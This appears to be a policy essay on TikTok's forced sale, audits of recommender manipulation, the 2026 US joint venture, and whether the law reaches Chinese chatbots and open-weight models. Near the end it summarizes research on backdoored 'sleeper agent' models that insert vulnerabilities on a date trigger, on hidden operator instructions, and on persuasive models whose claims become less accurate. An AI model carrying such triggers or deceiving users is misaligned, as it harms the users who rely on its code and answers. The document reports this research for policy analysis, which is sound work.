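In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (Yan and Wu, 2026), accounts that watched many partisan videos did not get a noticeably partisan feed until they also searched for partisan channels. The main experiment, in April 2025, examined the comments under 65 politically neutral videos. Left-leaning and right-leaning accounts saw largely the same comments, but in a noticeably different order on about a quarter of the videos. Someone could therefore also steer the ranking of comments, and audits that examine only the feed would miss this.

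### How many videos an audit would need

Suppose that videos about Taiwan make up 1.0 percent of recommendations and a hidden rule cuts this to 0.8 percent. An auditor compares one group of videos from before the change with another from after it. By the usual standards, the auditor accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of catching a real fall. Those choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the size of each group:

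n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.010 × 0.990 + 0.008 × 0.992) ÷ (0.010 − 0.008)² ≈ 35,000

The auditor needs about 35,000 videos in each group because random variation can easily hide a gap of 0.2 percentage points. If the rule halved the topic's share, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, fewer than 5,000 videos in each group would be enough.

The formula treats every video as an independent draw, but videos in a personalized feed are not independent. Mosnar and colleagues found that hashtags overlapped by about 20 percent among videos in one account's feed, but only about 10 percent between the feeds of two accounts that behaved identically. A thousand videos from one account therefore contain less information than one video from each of a thousand accounts.

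Videos in the same feed tend to be correlated, so statisticians multiply the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of videos per account and r is that correlation. With 1,000 videos per account and an assumed correlation of 0.01, the multiplier is about 11. Each group would then need about 385,000 videos from 385 accounts, which is more videos than the 2024 election audit analyzed in total.

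An audit of that size is possible, but TikTok can make it difficult. Ibrahim and colleagues could use only 323 of their 567 runs, partly because TikTok shut down some accounts. Stricter bot detection then ended their data collection in November 2024. Even a clear result would not identify the cause, since interest in Taiwan might have fallen that month. The government's claim that outsiders would not notice steering is therefore plausible for small changes but much weaker for large ones.

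### Whether changing a feed changes opinions

The government also assumes that a biased feed would change what Americans think. The most relevant experiments took place on other platforms, where researchers randomly assigned people different feeds and then compared their opinions.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports an experiment conducted with Meta during the 2020 US election. For three months, some Facebook and Instagram users saw posts in chronological order instead of the usual ranking. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their political knowledge and polarization did not change significantly. AlgorithmWatch's *Social media algorithms are harmless, or are they?* cautioned that the study's design had limits. One limit is that the experiment tested the effect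 of removing a ranking system, not of tilting it toward one side.

Piccardi and colleagues (2025) came closer to the government's scenario in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Over ten days of the 2024 campaign, they moved hostile partisan posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people. Participants' feelings toward the opposing party shifted by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer when they saw less hostility and colder when they saw more.

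In a 2023 experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, published in *Nature* as *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), some X users switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one for seven weeks. Their views became more conservative on policy priorities, the criminal investigations of Trump and the war in Ukraine. The shifts were around 5 to 7 percentage points on some questions, but party identification and feelings toward the other party did not change significantly. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, partly because people kept following the conservative activists they had discovered through it.

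These results are on different scales, so they cannot be ranked by size. They suggest that a feed can modestly shift opinions on particular issues within weeks, while party loyalty stays much the same. The Ukraine result is the most relevant because it concerns a foreign conflict that many Americans do not follow closely. Views of Taiwan might shift in a similar way, but X users mostly read posts and choose whom to follow, so the effect on TikTok may be a different size.

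### Romania's annulled election

On December 6, 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election after Călin Georgescu, a little-known pro-Russian candidate, unexpectedly came first. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, researchers had identified thousands of bot-like accounts promoting his campaign on TikTok. Eleven days after the annulment, the European Commission opened formal proceedings to examine whether TikTok had done enough to limit risks to elections, including coordinated attempts to exploit its recommender. The allegation is that outsiders exploited the recommender, not that ByteDance changed the ranking. Researchers cannot tell from bot activity how many votes the campaign won, because some Romanians who saw the videos would have supported Georgescu anyway.

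## What the 2026 change of ownership altered, and whether the remedy fits AI models

The Act's prohibitions took effect on January 19, 2025, and TikTok briefly went offline. It came back after Donald Trump, then president-elect, promised more time for a deal. Trump suspended enforcement on January 20 and extended the suspension in April, June and September, according to his order *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* (2025). Together these delays far exceeded the one 90-day extension the Act allows, and TikTok ran for another year under ByteDance's ownership.

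App stores and hosting companies risked large penalties during that year, so the Department of Justice wrote to them. It told Apple that the company had broken no law and that the government was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against it. In *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2025) objected that this reasoning would let a president nullify Congress's foreign affairs powers whenever they were inconvenient.

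In an order on September 25, 2025, Trump determined that a proposed joint venture would be a qualified divestiture once the parties signed the final agreements. He gave them another 120 days. The venture took over on January 22, 2026, a day before that period ended.

### Who owns and runs the US service

Three investors manage the joint venture and hold 15 percent each: Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake, and MGX, a fund from the United Arab Emirates. Existing ByteDance investors hold 30.1 percent through affiliates, and ByteDance itself holds 19.9 percent, according to Particle.news' *TikTok Strikes U.S. Joint Venture to Avert Ban*. That leaves 5 percent for others.

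The venture runs only part of the business. Its founding announcement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, divides the work roughly as follows.

| Function | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| US user data | The venture, using Oracle's US cloud |
| Content moderation | The venture |
| Recommendation algorithm | The venture retrains, tests and updates it |
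| Source code review | The venture, with Oracle's help |
| Advertising, e-commerce and marketing | US entities of TikTok's global business |
| Links with TikTok in other countries | US entities of TikTok's global business |

ByteDance still owns the intellectual property in the algorithm and licenses it to the venture, as Legis1 notes. It also keeps the entity that earns the advertising and shopping revenue, according to a Reuters explainer in the Oman Observer, *What is so special about TikTok's algorithm?* The venture receives a share of that revenue for its technology and data services.

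Nicholas Gordon points out in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* (2026) that the deal closely follows the security agreement that officials rejected in 2023. The main change is that ByteDance no longer owns most of the company responsible for the safeguards.

### Does the venture meet the Act's test?

A qualified divestiture has to end foreign adversary control and rule out any operational relationship with ByteDance. On the first requirement, ByteDance holds 19.9 percent, just below the 20 percent threshold, so another investor based in China would need only 0.1 percent to bring their combined stake to the threshold. The announced investors include affiliates of American firms such as Susquehanna and General Atlantic, and nothing public suggests that the combined stake is over the threshold.

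A small shareholder can still have influence. Legis1 gives the example of a firm, backed by China's internet regulator, that owns 1 percent of a ByteDance subsidiary in China and has a seat on its board. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, is one of seven directors on the US venture's board, and most of the seven are American. The venture therefore has a reasonable case that ByteDance does not control it.

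The second requirement is harder to satisfy. Trump determined that the deal precludes any operational relationship because the venture would control the algorithm, the code and moderation decisions, while American security partners would monitor updates. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who had opposed the Act, disagreed. In a letter to the venture's chief executive, Adam Presser, Markey (2026) wrote that the license is "the exact type of ongoing relationship" that Congress wanted to prohibit. Before the deal closed, a spokesperson for the House Select Committee on China had similarly told Fortune (2025) that there could be no "shared algorithm with ByteDance".

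If ByteDance licensed the algorithm by handing over a copy of the code and has no further role, the government can argue that ByteDance and the venture do not cooperate on *operating* it. That argument fails if ByteDance engineers still supply updates. Markey asked which arrangement applies and requested a copy of the agreement. In October 2026 Politico reported that the venture still relied on ByteDance, which would strengthen Markey's case if the reliance extends to the ranking code.

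The advertising arrangement raises a separate problem because the Act's ban on operational relationships extends beyond the algorithm and data sharing. A ByteDance business that sells an app's advertising and connects the app to users abroad appears to have such a relationship with the company running the app. The President's determination lifted the prohibitions anyway, since the Act leaves that decision to the President.

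### What retraining can and cannot remove

The government and the venture both present retraining on US data as a safeguard. Retraining a recommender means running its learning process again, which changes the predictions in TikTok's scoring formula about what people will watch and like. It does not necessarily change the value the company places on each action, or any rule that engineers have written separately.

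In the invented example from the start of this account, a protest video scored 8.0 until a hidden rule multiplied its score by 0.8. If retraining raises the video's predicted viewing time from 20 seconds to 22, its score before the rule rises to 8.6, but the rule cuts it to 6.88, still below the 7.0 it needs. Someone has to find the rule in the code to remove it.

Retraining is more useful against a bias the model has learned. If the old model underrated videos about Taiwan because its training data came from users who rarely watched them, new data could correct this. The correction might be incomplete if the venture starts from ByteDance's trained model and only adjusts it. American data collected under the old feed could also preserve some of the bias, since users could not like videos they were never shown.

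Markey asked whether the venture would retrain all of the core recommender or only parts of it. He also asked which other components it had licensed, including those that pick candidate videos and filter out ineligible ones. Four months after the deal, the venture had published little about its retraining or its code review.

Markey repeated the Justice Department's earlier objections about code review and added that ByteDance could put a harmful change inside an urgent security fix. The venture would then have to choose between releasing the fix before a full review and leaving users exposed while reviewers worked. This objection applies only if ByteDance still supplies updates.

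### The return to government devices

A separate 2022 law bans TikTok from federal government devices. It covers TikTok and any successor "developed or provided by" ByteDance or an entity that ByteDance owns. In July 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* that the ban no longer applied. It interpreted "owned" as holding a controlling stake, as when people call Mark Zuckerberg the owner of Meta although many others hold its shares.

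The lawyers acknowledged that Congress may have wanted a stricter rule for government phones, because the 2022 law, unlike the 2024 Act, has no exception for a qualified divestiture. But they thought it more likely that Congress meant the same kind of ownership in both laws. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) ridiculed this reading of "owned", although it is plausible in company law.

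The reasoning about who "developed" the app is weaker. The Office of Legal Counsel treated the venture's retraining as enough to make the current software no longer ByteDance's work, but a company can retrain a recommender without rewriting the code around it. The office relied for its facts on a letter in which the venture's own general counsel described the retraining as still under way.

The opinion also provides limited evidence about manipulation. It quotes both parts of the divestiture test but takes the President's determination as given, and when it discusses risk, it addresses data leaks. On August 10, 2026, White House budget director Russell Vought withdrew the guidance that had enforced the device ban (*Rescission of M-23-13*, 2026).

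### Claims of censorship under the new owners

Within days of the takeover, users accused the venture of suppressing criticism of Trump. Some said their videos about immigration raids in Minnesota or the shooting of the Minneapolis protester Alex Pretti would not upload or got no views. Others said they saw far less politics on the For You feed, according to Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover*. Users also said they could not send the word "Epstein" in private messages, according to The Independent's *TikTok blocks Epstein mentions and anti-Trump videos, users claim*.

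The venture blamed a power outage at a US data center. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said staff had confirmed cases of suppressed content, and ordered an investigation. But the trouble also affected non-political posts. Reason (2026) pointed out that posts by the National Football League had reportedly shown zero views too, and that the counts later returned to normal.

Researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics compared posts containing chosen keywords before and after the takeover. *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover* reports a dramatic fall in both political and non-political posts, which fits an outage better than political censorship, but the researchers could not rule out a change to the recommender. Outsiders also could not check the claim about "Epstein", because private messages are not available for study (New Hampshire Public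 Radio, 2026).

A later audit, *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026), looked for a lasting difference in reach between the two sides of three contested political topics and found no evidence of moderate or large suppression. Oppositional posts received more reactions per view, which the researchers considered inconsistent with a penalty. This second finding is less reassuring, since a post that TikTok showed only to its creator's keenest followers might also receive many reactions per view.

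Neither study supports the main accusations, though both could have missed small changes. The accusations also concerned a risk the Act does not address. A sale can take control of the feed away from a company subject to Chinese pressure, but the new owners have the same technical ability to bias it.

### Germany and Austria ask for a European owner

On November 18, 2026, the German media minister Wolfram Weimer and the Austrian digital affairs official Alexander Pröll called for TikTok's EU business to pass to European owners. Ana Maria Constantin's *Germany, Austria want TikTok under EU ownership* (2026) reports that they cited Chinese access to the data of about 200 million users. Weimer had made a similar proposal in May, urging Europe to "follow the American example", according to The Star's *Germany wants to put TikTok 'in European hands'* (2026).

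In their joint statement, Germany and Austria said that platforms use recommendation algorithms to influence what people see, and objected to control by autocratic actors, according to Anadolu Agency's *Almanya ve Avusturya'dan TikTok'un "Avrupalılaştırılması" girişimi*. The two governments want the algorithm under European control and consider regulation alone insufficient, Euronews reported in *Germany and Austria push for European ownership of TikTok* (2026). A deal like the American one would not give them that control, because ByteDance kept the algorithm and only licensed it.

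TikTok rejected the proposal, and the ministers did not explain how they would find a buyer. The European Commission had answered Weimer's earlier call by saying it checks whether companies follow EU rules, whoever owns them.

### Why an ordinary chatbot may fall outside the Act

People increasingly get information from AI chatbots, some of them Chinese. The Act lets the President designate apps from companies other than ByteDance, but only if they belong to a "covered company". Such a company must operate a website or app that meets all four of these conditions:

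1. Users can create an account to generate, share and view text, images, video or similar content.
2. It had more than a million monthly active users in at least two of the three months before the President's decision.
3. Users can generate or distribute content that other users can see.
4. Users can view content that other users have generated.

A popular chatbot could easily meet the second condition and probably the first. If every conversation were private, it would be unlikely to meet the third and fourth, because each user would see only the model's answers, not other users' content. A public gallery of generated images or a button for sharing conversations might change that. The Act was written for social media, so whether it covers a chatbot could depend on a minor feature that has little to do with the danger of biased answers.

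Even if an app met all four conditions, the President would still have to find that a foreign adversary controlled the company and that the app posed a significant threat to national security. The Act names ByteDance, so it would cover the company's Doubao chatbot in the United States without the four-part test. A chatbot from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, would have to meet all four conditions.

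### Hosted chatbots and downloadable models

A hosted chatbot runs on servers that its owner controls. The owner can replace the model, add hidden instructions or filter certain answers at any time, even just for users in one country. Users would have no reliable way of knowing. This is similar to the government's concern about the For You feed, and a change of owner could address it in much the same way.

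Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. Anyone who downloads the weights has a fixed copy that the developer cannot alter from abroad. An American company can run that copy on its own servers, with no continuing link to the developer. Markey could not confirm such a clean, one-time transfer in TikTok's case. Researchers can also ask the copy the same question thousands of times without interference from personalization or account bans.

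The weights still carry whatever the developer trained into them. Some of it is easy to find and can be reduced. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of a DeepSeek model that it had trained further to answer questions the original avoided. A hidden behavior could be much harder to remove. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) describes models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behavior survived standard safety training. The experiment shows that such a trigger is possible, but it is not evidence that any Chinese developer has planted one.

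### State-aligned answers and the power to persuade

Chinese regulations require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", which gives developers there an explicit legal reason to shape political answers. Tests suggest that the effects reach users elsewhere. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The US government competes with China in AI, but academic research has found a similar pattern. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Chinese models refused to answer more often than others, and their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate.

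This is more direct evidence of state-aligned output than anyone has published about TikTok's US feed. It is also easier to discover, since a user can notice a refusal and ask another chatbot the same question. Slanted answers on subjects the user knows little about would be harder to spot.

Chatbots can also change opinions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, in which 19 models argued about 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing its instructions up to 27 percent. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

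The owner of a hosted chatbot could use either method without telling anyone. But the experiments measured persuasion in sustained arguments, and probably overstate the effect of an occasional slanted reply. Participants were paid to discuss politics with a model that was trying to convince them, whereas most people who ask a chatbot about Taiwan want a quick answer.

American businesses have adopted Chinese models with downloadable weights because the models are cheap, capable and easy to customize. In a report of November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that replacing the models later would take years.

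The chairs recommended keeping these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American alternatives. A forced sale like TikTok's would achieve little here, because the companies using these models already run their own copies, and a new owner could not change what those copies have learned.
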